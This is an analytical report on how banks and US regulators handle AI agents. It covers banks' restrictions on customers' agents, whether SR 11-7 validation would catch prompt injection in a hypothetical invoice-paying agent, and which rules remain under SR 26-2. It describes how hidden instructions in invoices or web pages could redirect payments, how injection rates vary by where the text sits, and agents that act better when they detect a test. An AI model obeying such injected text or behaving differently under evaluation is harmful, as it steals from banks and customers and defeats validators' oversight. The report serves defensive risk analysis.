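Banks have said much more about their customers' agents than about their own. In September 2026, Meta launched a personal agent called Muse. It can send emails, book travel, and see a user's balances, transactions and investments through the financial data company Plaid. Later that month, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks* that six major banks had warned of fraud, privacy and payment risks from agents that shop for their users.

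Restrictions on agents became public in October. Dimon announced JPMorganChase's on an investor call on 13 October. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) described the limits at two more of the largest US banks. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, then reported that several banks had found unauthorised agents operating in customers' accounts. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) also covered the brokerage Charles Schwab, and BNN Bloomberg's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026) reported similar decisions in Canada.

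| Institution | What it restricts | Main reason given | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorganChase | Outside agents that log in to accounts or act on them | Risk to clients and the bank from "rogue agents" | Hong |
| Citi | Outside agents that log in or carry out transactions | Protection of accounts and information | Albu |
| Bank of America | Agents' access to consumer deposits | Unsettled liability for payments that AI authorises | Albu |
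| Morgan Stanley | Outside agents on its platforms | Security concerns, according to unnamed sources | Mills |
| Charles Schwab | Unauthorised agents | Control over authentication and the customer's experience | Dunya News |
| RBC | Outside personal agents in online banking and other logged-in services | Safety and security | BNN Bloomberg |
| BMO | AI agents on its digital services, including any transactions | Protection of clients | BNN Bloomberg |

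Much of the trouble comes from customers giving agents their usernames and passwords, which lets the agents log in as the customers. One bank executive told Mills that it is hard to tell one agent from another, or to know whether the customer authorised an agent. Some agents have contacted call centres or taken steps that seemed independent of their users' instructions.

The agent may have taken those unexplained steps because it made a mistake, because the customer gave it an instruction that the bank never saw, or because a web page or email redirected it. These cases could look identical to the bank, which sees only a valid login followed by an order. None of the banks' explanations quoted in these reports mentions prompt injection, and "rogue" could mean any of the three.

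It is also unclear how common the problem is. The executives who spoke to Mills anonymously called the situation horrifying. But Morgan Stanley said it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, gets a daily count of blocked agents and said there were "not many". Banks can count only the agents they detect, so a low count might mean that few agents use their platforms or that many go undetected.

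Liability gives banks another reason for caution. A person in the industry told Dunya News that if a customer has shared a password, the bank can't treat the resulting transactions as unauthorised. Suppose a web page redirects a customer's agent, which then sends the customer's savings to a thief. The customer never wanted the payment but chose the agent and gave it the password, and the bank carried out an order that looked valid. Albu reports that officials think the law may need to be clearer about how customers authorise such systems and who pays when something goes wrong.

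Banks also stand to lose money if customers' agents work as intended. An agent could move idle cash from a checking account, which pays 0.1% on average in the US, to an account that pays 3.3% to 5%. JPMorganChase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Albu cites an estimate from the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that paying 3% on that money would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined earnings. JPMorganChase had already warned investors in its filing that agents might take over customers' financial decisions. The security concerns are real, but because the banks also have a large financial reason to restrict agents, the restrictions are poor evidence of how dangerous the banks believe agents to be.

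Most of the banks have allowed read-only access to customers' data, or are moving towards it, so that an agent can see an account without acting on it. JPMorganChase and Citi direct customers to open banking providers, which share account data with the customer's permission. Read-only access prevents a redirected agent from moving money through that connection. It protects privacy less, because an agent that can read a customer's transactions and also use email could send them to a stranger.

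Meta is working with Sierra, an AI customer service company, on a standard called Poppy, which would let a personal agent identify itself and show that it has the customer's permission. This would help distinguish agents from people, but an agent with a valid identity and permission could still follow an instruction hidden in a web page.

Bank of America has said that a person should approve money leaving an account. The hypothetical payments agent would not meet that standard when it paid an invoice. A bank has reason to trust its own agent more than a customer's, because it chooses the model, sets the spending limit and keeps the logs. But its agent still has to read invoices written by suppliers.

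## Would validation under SR 11-7 detect an agent that can be redirected?

A validator who knew about prompt injection could have used SR 11-7 to find the weakness in the hypothetical bank's payments agent, but one who ran only the checks that suit a credit model would probably have missed it. Both results were possible because SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), set out what a bank should establish about a model and mostly let the bank choose the tests. This assumes the bank sent its agent for validation before April 2026, when regulators replaced the guidance.

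### Was the agent a model?

The agencies defined a model as a method, system or approach that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". A model had three components: one took in data and assumptions, one processed them into estimates, and one turned the estimates into useful business information. The inputs could be entirely qualitative, such as an expert's judgement, as long as the output was quantitative.

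An invoice is input data and a language model is a mathematical method, but the agent's output is harder to fit into SR 11-7's definition of a model, which requires quantitative estimates. When the agent pays an invoice, it copies the amount and account number from the invoice and doesn't estimate them. It mainly produces an action, and none of the three components of a model in SR 11-7 carries out actions. A bank could reply that everything a language model writes is based on quantitative estimates, because the model estimates the probability of each possible next token, but by that argument a tool that drafts office memos would also be a model.

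The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group for retail banks, raised the same doubt in a letter to the White House's science and technology office. It accepted that generative AI relies on quantitative methods but said it was unclear whether the resulting text or images were quantitative estimates. It also acknowledged that the OCC's handbook for examiners had said since 2021 that AI tools might fall within the guidance. The ambiguity was real, although the association had a reason to stress it because it wanted regulators to declare some kinds of AI outside the definition.

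If the agent was not a model under SR 11-7, the guidance on validation, yearly review and model inventories did not apply to it. The agencies covered such cases only in a footnote, where they recommended "a rigorous control process" for more qualitative approaches but gave no details. A bank could have left the agent out of its inventory while still following the guidance, and no validator would have examined it.

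Some bank staff read the guidance more broadly. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025), written by seven Wells Fargo employees, treats generative AI as model risk and works out what each part of SR 11-7 would require for it. The employees wrote in their own names, so the paper isn't evidence of what Wells Fargo does. The rest of this test assumes that the hypothetical bank agreed with them and put its agent in the inventory.

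### Error, misuse or neither

The Federal Reserve and OCC identified two causes of model risk. The first was errors in the model, judged against its design objective and business use. The second was wrong use, which included running a sound model outside the environment it was designed for.

A redirected agent seems to fit neither description. Developers train language models to follow instructions in text, and the agent followed one. Nobody altered its code, the payment tool worked, and staff used the agent only for the job the bank had approved.

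This objection holds if the bank validates only the language model, but not if it validates the whole agent. The bank built the agent to pay suppliers what it owes them, so a payment to a thief is inaccurate even if the language model did what its developer trained it to do. A system listed in the bank's inventory as "language model, version 5" could therefore pass a validation that it would fail if listed as "supplier payments agent".

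Redirection by outside text arguably also counts as wrong use of a model. An agent that may follow instructions in the text it reads is reasonably safe where only authorised people can write to it. A bank that connects such an agent to a public mailbox and a payment system has moved it into a different environment.

One part of the definition fits agents badly under any reading. Model risk was the risk from *decisions based on* a model's outputs, which assumes that somebody decides something after the model has finished. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), by the Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee, puts the absence of this step first among the differences between agents and older models. The paper is preliminary, and the views are their own. They conclude that a validator should measure how far-reaching and irreversible an agent's actions can be, instead of how far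 its estimates miss. For the payments agent, that means finding out how many $10,000 payments could leave before anyone noticed, which accuracy scores don't measure.

### What a review of the design could find

Validation under SR 11-7 had three parts: evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. In the first, validators reviewed the model's design by reading the documentation, examining the evidence behind the design choices, and checking those choices against published research and sound industry practice.

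This part of validation is the most likely to have caught the problem, possibly without any testing. A diagram of the payments agent would show that outsiders write the invoices, that the model reads them together with its operator's instructions, and that the same model can send money. Published research had covered that combination since 2024, when AgentDojo included a simulated bank account under this kind of attack. A validator would have found this work quickly by searching for research on agents, but might have missed it by searching for research on invoice processing instead.

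SR 11-7 also called for tests that resemble an attack. Developers were to try extreme input values to find where a model stopped working, and validators were to vary several inputs at once in case they interacted unexpectedly. The agencies added that a model might be unstable if a small change in its inputs produced an unexpectedly large change in its outputs. For the payments agent, this suggests adding a sentence to a genuine invoice and checking whether the agent sends the money to a different account. A validator could fairly have read these passages as a call for adversarial testing, even though the agencies wrote them with numbers in mind.

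But such tests are much harder to design for text. For a credit model, "extreme" has an obvious meaning, so the validator can set an applicant's income to zero or the unemployment rate to 25%. Sentences have no such scale. A validator taking the same approach might try a blank invoice, an invoice for $9,999.99 and an invoice in Portuguese, and the agent could handle all three correctly but still be easy to redirect. Someone has to search for the dangerous inputs, and the result depends heavily on how well they search, as the gap between Anthropic's two automated attackers showed.

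The Wells Fargo paper shows how one group of validators turned these passages into tests. For robustness, Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest replacing words with synonyms, adding misspellings or changing the order of retrieved documents, then checking that the model's output still means the same. They also note a high risk of adversarial attack and recommend extensive testing against jailbreaking, in which someone words a request so that a model ignores its safety restrictions. Both kinds of test are useful, but neither quite fits the payments agent. The robustness tests preserve the meaning of the text, whereas an injection adds a new instruction. The jailbreaking tests are mainly about users who try to extract confidential information, but in the invoice attack the user is an honest employee and the hostile text comes from a third party.

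A validator would also have trouble explaining why the model acted on one sentence and not another. According to GAO, regulators have warned that poor explainability can keep a bank from understanding whether a model is conceptually sound and can hinder independent review. This makes it much harder to certify that the agent is safe, but it is less of an obstacle to finding that the agent is unsafe, because one redirected test payment is enough to show that.

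### What monitoring would pick up

The second part of validation, ongoing monitoring, began when a model went into use. It included process verification, in which the bank confirmed that data inputs were still accurate, complete and suited to the model's purpose, and that nobody could change the model's code without approval and a record of the change.

The checks on data and on instructions are separate for ordinary software, but an invoice read by an agent can contain both. Change control would log an employee's edit to the agent's standing instructions, but it would not log a new instruction in a supplier's invoice, which would change the agent's behaviour for that payment only. The check on data inputs is more promising, provided the bank takes "accurate" to include whether an invoice is genuine.

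Monitoring also included counting overrides, the cases in which staff ignored or reversed a model's output. A high rate suggested that the model needed work. But the payments agent releases anything up to $10,000 without approval, so staff have few chances to override it, and a low count would be weak evidence that it is safe.

Benchmarking compares a model's outputs with those of an alternative, so how well it worked would depend on the alternative. If the bank gave the same invoice to a second language model, both might follow the injected instruction. Their matching outputs could then give the bank false comfort, a risk the Federal Reserve and OCC cautioned about. A simple program that looked up the supplier's account number in the bank's own records would immediately show a mismatch with the redirected payment.

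*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, by three consultants, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), offers some evidence of what monitoring finds in practice. It describes agents that check the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. The process used to take several days, but the agents finish it the same day in about four out of five cases. Adversarial testing missed two of the three reported failures, which internal audit or observation of the live system later uncovered. In one case, an outdated policy in the agents' document store led them to demand extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. The consultants also found that nobody could match the logs of the agents' tool calls to individual cases.

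These findings support ongoing monitoring, which is good at catching faults that recur in everyday work, such as an outdated policy that affects many customers until someone notices. Monitoring is less likely to catch an injection, which may affect only one payment. The fault in the logs also matters for the payments agent, because a bank with the same fault would struggle to work out which invoice had redirected a payment, or whether other invoices had done so too.

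### Comparing results with ordinary business

Outcomes analysis, the third part, compared a model's outputs with what later happened. In its best-known form, back-testing, the bank checked forecasts against results from a period that developers had not used to build the model. The bank could similarly give the agent last year's invoices and compare its payments with those staff made.

Testing the agent on last year's invoices would be a good way to find misread amounts and duplicate payments, but not prompt injection. Those invoices probably contain no injections, because nobody had a reason to write instructions to an agent before the bank had one.

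Error thresholds are another problem. Banks set acceptable levels of error, and the agencies expected them to redevelop a model whose results consistently fell outside those levels. If an agent pays 5,000 invoices a month and the bank accepts errors in 0.5% of them, 25 payments can be wrong each month. An attacker could redirect 25 payments of $10,000 each and take $250,000 a month without exceeding that limit, as long as the agent made no other errors. This tolerance makes sense for accidental errors, many of which are small or easy to reverse, but an attacker aims for the largest amount the agent will pay and doesn't intend to return it.

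Nagaraj and Lee simulate an agent for which attacks occur in 3% of sessions but account for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. They chose the inputs for illustration, so the percentages don't describe any actual bank. But it is plausible that an attack makes harmful actions more likely, harder to detect and wider in scope at the same time. In their example, multiplying the average probability, severity and reach of harm as if they were independent understates the expected loss by about half.

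A bank's history is a better guide to future credit losses than to future attacks. Past default rates give some indication of future ones because recessions don't target the weaknesses in a bank's model. An attacker looks for those weaknesses, and may abandon a method once the bank has learned to recognise it.

Outcomes analysis would eventually detect a redirected payment, since the real supplier would complain. The agencies also recommended early-warning measures for models whose results take a long time to arrive. Matching payments against suppliers' statements every day would be consistent with that advice and would reduce the bank's losses. Both checks, however, would detect the redirection only after the agent had passed validation and the attacker had been paid.

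### What 300 clean tests establish

Suppose the validator runs 300 randomly chosen invoices through the agent and finds no failures. If the agent's true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which is about 4.9% at p = 1% and lower for any higher p. The validator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%.

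Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A single failure in the 300 tests would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

Even with a bound of 1%, an attacker can raise the chance of success by trying repeatedly. If the true rate is at the bound after n clean tests, an attacker who makes k independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.05^(k/n). The table gives this probability for the 200 invoices in the earlier example.

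| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of at least one success in 200 attempts, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | nearly 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 45% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 18% |
| 11,700 | 0.026% | 5% |

The true rate may be far below the bound, so these are worst cases that the tests don't rule out. But an attacker who makes as many attempts as the validator could have up to a 95% chance of succeeding, however many that is. To rule out a likely success, a validator has to run many more tests than the number of attempts an attacker would make.

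The more serious limitation is that the calculation covers only inputs like the ones tested. If one in every 10,000 invoices contains an injection and the agent obeys half of those injections, a random sample of 300 invoices would include an injection about 3% of the time. The validator would see a redirected payment about 1.5% of the time, so the agent would pass the test in more than 98 cases out of 100. The 1% bound would be correct for ordinary business, but it would not apply once an attacker started sending invoices.

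So the validator needs to test varied hostile invoices. Rewordings of the same attack tend to succeed or fail together, so 30 attacks with ten rewordings each amount to only about 30 independent tests, and the bound is then nearly 10%.

How text reaches the agent also matters. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, ran 13 language models on AgentDojo's tasks, including the banking ones. They placed identical injected text either in a tool's result or in its description, which tells the agent what the tool does. Gemini 3 Flash followed the injection 8.8% of the time when it was in the result and 74.6% when it was in the description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. Moving the text reversed which model was safer in 35 of the 78 possible pairs, so a bank choosing the safer of two models would often have made a different choice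 depending on where the test placed the text.

Most models varied much less than these two. For the median model, testing only tool results understated the higher of the two rates by 1.4 percentage points. An invoice reaches the payments agent as a tool result, so tool results are the right place for the bank to start testing. But a tool's supplier writes its description, and 300 invoice tests without a redirection would not put an upper limit on the risk from that description.

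*Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that an agent may act differently when given the same prompt twice. If a particular invoice redirects the agent 5% of the time, a validator who tests that invoice once will miss the problem 95% of the time. Testing it 60 times would reveal the problem with about 95% probability.

### Who would do the challenging

Detection depends largely on who does the testing, which SR 11-7 addressed through effective challenge. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that effective challenge required incentives, competence and influence, and they did not limit the role to statisticians. To be competent to challenge an agent that outsiders can send text to, a tester needs to know how to attack one.

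Nagaraj and Lee treat independent red-teaming as the equivalent of effective challenge for agents, though they call the fit partial because the opponent adapts. They would reward a red team for finding easy attacks that work widely, since a sensible attacker would prefer those to one spectacular but difficult attack. They also say that a language model may detect a test and behave better than it does in service, a problem that validators of bank models have not had to face. A red team should therefore make its tests as realistic as possible, with believable suppliers and amounts.

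Large banks employ people with these skills, but often in a different department. Bhattacharyya and colleagues classify cybersecurity as a "non-model" risk of generative AI, alongside technology and third-party risk. This division is reasonable, and a security team would probably test the payments agent better than credit modellers would. But each team might rely on the other to test for redirection. The validators might check that the agent reads invoices accurately, and the security team might check that intruders can't reach the server, without either team sending the agent an invoice written to redirect it. SR 11-7 offered some protection against this because it called for internal audit to judge whether the bank's model risk management was comprehensive.

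Influence may matter most. If validation revealed significant deficiencies, the bank was to forbid use of the model, or permit it only under very tight constraints, until it fixed them. The agencies also accepted that no amount of validation could eliminate model risk, and listed limits on use among the remedies. Such limits suit prompt injection, a weakness nobody can fully remove, so a validator would have had good grounds to insist on a lower payment limit or human approval.

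The Wells Fargo paper includes one such control, which would keep a model's output out of automated workflows and have a trained person review it before any decision. A payments agent that releases money by itself could not meet that condition. If the hypothetical bank had adopted the control, its validator would have rejected the agent as designed, even without knowing about prompt injection.

### When the supplier changes the model

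The payments agent runs on an outside company's model. Under SR 11-7, banks using vendor products were to obtain evidence of how the vendor had developed the product, its test results and a clear account of its limitations, and then validate their own use of it. Where the vendor kept its code secret, banks could rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, which don't require access to the code. A bank can also test its own agent with hostile invoices without knowing how the model works.

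AI developers publish test results that supply part of this evidence in some detail. But the Consumer Bankers Association reported that banks could struggle to get even part of the information the guidance called for, especially small and mid-sized banks dealing with large AI companies. Even a bank that received everything it asked for might still know little about its own agent, because the developer tested with different tools and instructions.

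Validation may also come too late. The agencies recommended reviewing each model at least once a year and validating any material change. A yearly review would be far too slow for a bank that adopted each new Anthropic model. Validating material changes would cover the gap only if the bank knew about the change and considered it material.

A supplier can also use more than one model to answer requests. Anthropic, for example, has a filter that sends some requests to an older model. The agencies suggested that banks list each model's underlying components, including other models, in their inventories. A bank that did this would have a reason to find out about such a filter and test both models.

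Recent proposals would make the rule on changes more explicit. Nagaraj and Lee would have the bank validate the agent again whenever the vendor updates the model. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026), written by consultants at the Italian firm Prometeia, proposes rerunning only accepted cases, known failures and high-risk scenarios after any change to the model, its instructions or its tools. It warns that a new model may score higher on a benchmark and still use tools less reliably or refuse different requests. This approach takes less work than full revalidation and is probably more realistic if models change every few weeks, but it tests for known failures and may miss new ones.

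*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adds changes in an agent's credentials and surroundings to the list. Raising the hypothetical bank's payment limit from $10,000 to $50,000 would make each successful redirection worth five times as much, without changing how easy the language model is to redirect. Only a bank that had validated the whole agent, not just the language model, would treat the new limit as a model change.

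### Proposals to extend validation

Bank practitioners and academics disagree about how much of SR 11-7 still works for agents. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) argues that even generative AI that takes no actions exceeds the practical limits of existing frameworks, and that agents make the risks worse. *From Model Risk to Agent Risk*, a practitioner's blog post, defends the older approach. It concedes that SR 11-7 had no section on prompt injection, but argues that its three main questions apply to any technology: whether the approach is sound, whether it keeps performing as intended, and whether results justify continued use. The post proposes answering them by testing the whole system, including whether the agent stays within its permissions and asks a person for help when it should.

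The defence is right about the questions but less convincing about the methods, because a bank that answered those questions with back-tests and random samples would get the wrong answer for the payments agent. Papers that propose specific new checks are therefore more useful.

Payzun and colleagues argue that a bank should never approve a financial language model system on benchmark scores alone. For agents, they recommend three levels of evidence. The first is the final result, the second adds partial information such as the documents the agent retrieved, and the third is a full record of each tool call, including the values the agent passed. The third level matters for the payments agent, which might report "invoice paid" after sending the money to a thief. Only the record of the payment call would show the wrong account.

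They also recommend replaying a task with one part changed, such as a different language model or a fixed tool result, to find out which part caused a failure. Their acceptance tests include prompt injection. For agents whose actions have large effects, they suggest a period in "shadow mode", when the agent works on live cases but its decisions have no effect. The paper draws on experience at financial institutions but gives no figures, so a reader can't tell how often these checks find a problem or what they cost.

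In the system that Guda and colleagues deployed, an earlier stage extracted the required fields from each document and passed only those to the language model. They found that this reduced the opportunity for prompt injection but did not eliminate it, since an attacker could still put crafted text inside a field. A similar stage in front of the payments agent would probably discard a stray instruction at the bottom of an invoice. It would not stop an attacker from entering a false account number in the account number field, which is ordinary invoice fraud and needs a check against the supplier's records. The evidence for this design comes from one system, as reported by the people who deployed it.

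Nagaraj and Lee depart furthest from the old methods. They would replace the model inventory with a register that ranks agents by how many steps they take between human checks, how easily the bank can reverse their actions, and how much they can reach. They also prove that if a harmful action can't be undone and is serious enough to exceed the bank's tolerance, no amount of detection or recovery can make the agent acceptable, and the bank has to remove the agent's ability to take the action.

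The proof assumes that human review can't stop the action in time. That may be true of an agent that sends payments instantly, but a bank can give reviewers time by holding each payment until someone approves it. The paper acknowledges that if reviewers can block some of the harmful actions, the result weakens and review can partly replace prevention. It also leaves open how to estimate the probabilities its method needs, because attackers may not behave in the future as they have in the past.

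None of these proposals has become a standard. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* observes that the industry has no shared way to describe, validate or benchmark the reliability of its agents. One bank could call its payments agent validated after testing it against 3,000 varied attacks, while another could do so after replaying last year's invoices. Customers and investors would have no way to tell the difference.

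## Which US rules apply to agents now that SR 11-7 has been replaced?

No US model risk guidance now covers the hypothetical bank's payments agent. SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI. The agent therefore falls under general banking law, which binds the bank whatever software it uses. That law has no rules specific to agents, and how much of it applies depends largely on whose money and data an attacker could reach.

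### What SR 26-2 covers and leaves out

The Federal Reserve and OCC, joined this time by the FDIC, now count something as a model only if it is quantitative and complex, rests on theory from statistics, economics or finance, and produces numerical estimates from data. This is narrower than the 2011 definition. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that a method now has to be complex and that applying mathematical theories is no longer enough. The agencies also exclude simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet sums, and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

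In a footnote, the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving." They did not explain further or define "generative" or "agentic." Even without the footnote, the payments agent would have trouble meeting the new definition, as it did the old one, because it produces payments rather than estimates.

Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls for such systems, as for any other tool the guidance doesn't cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that agents are not exempt from risk management and that the general expectations for banks still apply to them. That seems right, but those expectations don't require a bank to test its agent with a hostile invoice or specify who should run the test. A validator working under SR 11-7 could at least cite its passages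 on extreme inputs to support such a test.

SR 26-2 still covers AI that is neither generative nor agentic, with some odd results. Suppose a bank uses a fraud model to estimate the chance that each invoice is fake before its payments agent handles it. SR 26-2 covers the fraud model but not the agent. It also doesn't cover a simple program that compares the account number on an invoice with the bank's records, although that program might protect the bank better than the fraud model.

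Mixed systems are harder to classify. A lender might use a language model to read applicants' tax returns and pass the income figures to an ordinary credit model. The agencies treat input quality as part of a model's risk, so whoever validates the credit model has a reason to ask whether text in a tax return could change the income figure. Agents whose output feeds such a model are therefore less fully excluded. The payments agent gets no such indirect check because its output goes to the payment system.

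The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but a smaller bank may also have significant model risk if it has many complex models or business beyond traditional community banking. Customers Bank has $25.9 billion in assets. Its employees have built 500 agents and custom AI models, but these might not make SR 26-2 more relevant to the bank, because many of them are presumably generative and so don't count as models.

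The agencies also wrote that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". This concession is limited, because they cite their existing regulations on the role of guidance and add that they may still act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

The table compares the payments agent with a model that estimates borrowers' chances of default, at a bank with more than $30 billion in assets.

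| Question | Credit model | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Does SR 26-2 cover it? | Yes | No |
| Who checks it before use? | Experts independent enough to challenge it | Whoever the bank chooses |
| What happens after launch? | The bank monitors it and compares its estimates with results | Whatever the bank's own policy requires |
| What if a vendor supplies it? | The bank validates the vendor's product | The bank follows the separate guidance on third parties |
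| Can an examiner criticise the bank just for ignoring SR 26-2? | No | No |

The rules for the credit model are also looser than before. SR 11-7 recommended a review at least once a year, whereas SR 26-2 lets the timing depend on the model and how often it changes. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete if it limits the model's use or watches it more closely. That approach would suit the payments agent too. For example, the bank could cap the agent's payments at $500 until it had finished testing the agent with hostile invoices. SR 26-2 doesn't stop a bank from doing this, or from keeping its agent in the model inventory.

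The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew the model risk booklet from the OCC's handbook for examiners.

### The binding law that remains

Congress requires the banking agencies to set safety and soundness standards, which say that a bank needs internal controls and information systems suited to its size and the risks of its activities. These include clear lines of authority, effective risk assessment and adequate procedures to safeguard assets. An agent that will send $10,000 to a new account because of an instruction in an invoice is hard to reconcile with the duty to safeguard assets, unless the bank has other controls, such as a daily limit on total transfers. But the standards don't specify a particular test, so a bank that has never tested whether outside text can redirect its agent could still argue that it meets them.

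The agencies issued these standards as guidelines, but they carry more force than SR 26-2. If a bank falls short, its regulator may demand a plan to correct the problem, but doesn't have to. If it does and the bank fails to submit an acceptable plan or carry it out, the regulator must order a correction. The OCC and FDIC explained in the Federal Register that departing from such guidelines is not a violation of banking law, so their examiners can't issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) just because the agent falls short of the standards.

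The agencies' information security standards under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 come closer to requiring a test for prompt injection. A bank must have a written security programme to protect customer information, identify reasonably foreseeable threats to that information, assess how likely and how damaging they are, and regularly test its key controls. It must also require its service providers, by contract, to protect the data. Prompt injection is a foreseeable threat, since model developers publish success rates for it. If an agent can open customers' records, a bank would struggle to explain why it never tested whether outside text could make the agent disclose them.

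These standards protect only nonpublic personal information about people who use the bank for personal, family or household purposes, so they don't cover a supplier's account number. If the payments agent can look up only suppliers' accounts, the standards barely apply to it, but if it can also look up customers' accounts, they apply in full. The bank's legal duty to test may therefore depend on the agent's permissions. Because these standards are also guidelines, falling short of them would presumably not be enough for an MRA either.

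The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, protect consumers' accounts. They don't apply to the fake supplier invoice, because the agent pays it with the bank's own money. They would apply if the bank had a similar agent pay bills from customers' personal accounts. A customer who promptly reports an unauthorised transfer usually owes nothing, or at most $50 if a card or access code was lost or stolen. The bank normally has ten business days to investigate, or 45 days if it returns the money provisionally.

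Regulation E's definition of an unauthorised transfer excludes transfers that the bank or its employee initiates, so a transfer by the bank's own redirected agent might not technically be unauthorised. The customer should still get the money back, because an incorrect transfer is an error that the bank must correct, and under the official commentary consumers aren't liable for an employee's fraudulent or mistaken transfers.

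A customer who uses a personal agent has less protection. The definition of an unauthorised transfer also excludes transfers by anyone the customer gave the means of access, until the customer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. That is probably why some people in the industry think a shared password makes an agent's transactions authorised. But if a web page redirects the agent, the customer never gave access to the thief behind the page, and the regulation doesn't address that case.

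Banks also have to report some security incidents to their regulators, but that duty begins only after something has gone wrong.

### What an examiner can still demand

An OCC or FDIC examiner can issue an MRA for a breach of banking law, including the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. The agencies intend to do so only for substantive violations, such as those that form a repeated pattern or do more than minimal harm to customers. "More than minimal" is a lower bar than "material", so if a bill-paying agent sent several customers' money to thieves and the bank then failed to follow the Act, the bank's violation might well meet it. But the two agencies won't issue MRAs for breaches of federal consumer financial law at banks with more than $10 billion in assets, because Congress gave that supervision to the CFPB.

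The supplier invoice involves no consumer, so the examiner would have to show that the bank departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and that material financial harm could reasonably be expected.

The accepted standards for agents are unclear. Some banks and others who commented on the rule asked the OCC and FDIC to explain how the test would apply to emerging risks and novel activities, and one wanted a published list of standards. The agencies declined to write one and left it to examiners' judgement, "based on objective facts and sound reasoning". They also agreed that a bank doesn't have to follow best practice. The exclusion in SR 26-2 makes that judgement harder, because examiners can't point to federal model risk guidance on how a prudent bank tests an agent. They could cite warnings from model developers and security agencies, and the OCC and FDIC reserve the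 right to find even a widespread practice imprudent.

Material harm may be a bigger obstacle. The harm has to affect the bank's capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. An attacker who sends enough invoices will probably redirect a payment eventually, but $10,000 isn't material to a bank of any size. Even a hundred such payments would cost a bank that earns $250 million a year only 0.4% of its profit. The examiner would need to show that losses could grow much larger, for instance because nobody would notice for months or because the agent can reach other systems.

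The agencies set a lower threshold for material harm at larger and riskier banks, where they may consider harm to a single line of business. But they don't expect to count harm to a narrow product or service that is immaterial to the bank overall, and paying suppliers could easily fall into that category.

Their main cybersecurity example is old software that a bank no longer updates. They consider it serious partly because other controls may not make up for it. Prompt injection is also a weakness that nobody can fully repair, but controls outside the model can limit the damage considerably. The hypothetical bank would point to its $10,000 limit. The examiner's best reply would be that the limit applies to each payment, not to the total.

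If the case for an MRA fails, the examiner can still make a supervisory observation, which doesn't oblige the bank to act or even to tell its board. The examiner can't demand a plan, track whether the bank does anything, or turn the observation into an MRA just because the bank has ignored it for years. Circumstances have to change before it can become an MRA, such as through a theft or a much higher payment limit. The agencies can still use the facts behind the observation to support the bank's supervisory rating.

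The Federal Reserve has adopted comparable standards through guidance for the banks it supervises, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

### The campaign to reverse the limits

Supporters of the new limits, such as the think tank American Action Forum, argue that the limits will curb overreach by examiners, make supervision more consistent and reduce compliance costs. The OCC expects banks to save more than $100 million a year because it will issue fewer MRAs.

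Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has opposed the limits since they were proposed. In February 2026, she and four other senators urged the OCC and FDIC to withdraw the proposal, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026). They argued that examiners would have to ignore unlikely but catastrophic risks and wait until harm was evident, as American Banker's *Warren targets narrowed bank risk oversight proposal* reported. The agencies answer that "reasonably foreseeable" covers more than the most likely outcome. They say an examiner could have used this test in 2022 to issue an MRA to a bank vulnerable to a large rise in interest rates.

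That answer is less reassuring for prompt injection. An examiner can use the long history of interest rates to show that a large rise is plausible. There is no confirmed public case of a thief redirecting a bank's own agent, so an examiner who predicted large losses could more easily be accused of speculating, and the agencies don't accept speculation as grounds for a matter requiring attention (MRA).

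Warren later brought AI into her argument in a June letter to the Treasury Secretary, which the Senate Banking Committee published. She warned that AI models could help attackers find and exploit weaknesses in banks' software while the government was cutting the number of bank examiners. The October call for regulators to scrap the limits, which Law360 reported, made a similar argument. Both concern AI-enabled threats in general. Criminals who use AI to break into a bank pose a different problem from an invoice that redirects the bank's own agent, although the same limits on criticism apply to both.

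Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and PYMNTS's *Warren Poised to Lead Senate Banking as FinTechs Weigh Launch Risks* (2026) reported that Warren was expected to chair the Senate Banking Committee. A chair can hold hearings and press regulators for documents, but can't repeal the rule. Only the agencies or a new law could do that, and the president could veto the law.

### The promised request for information

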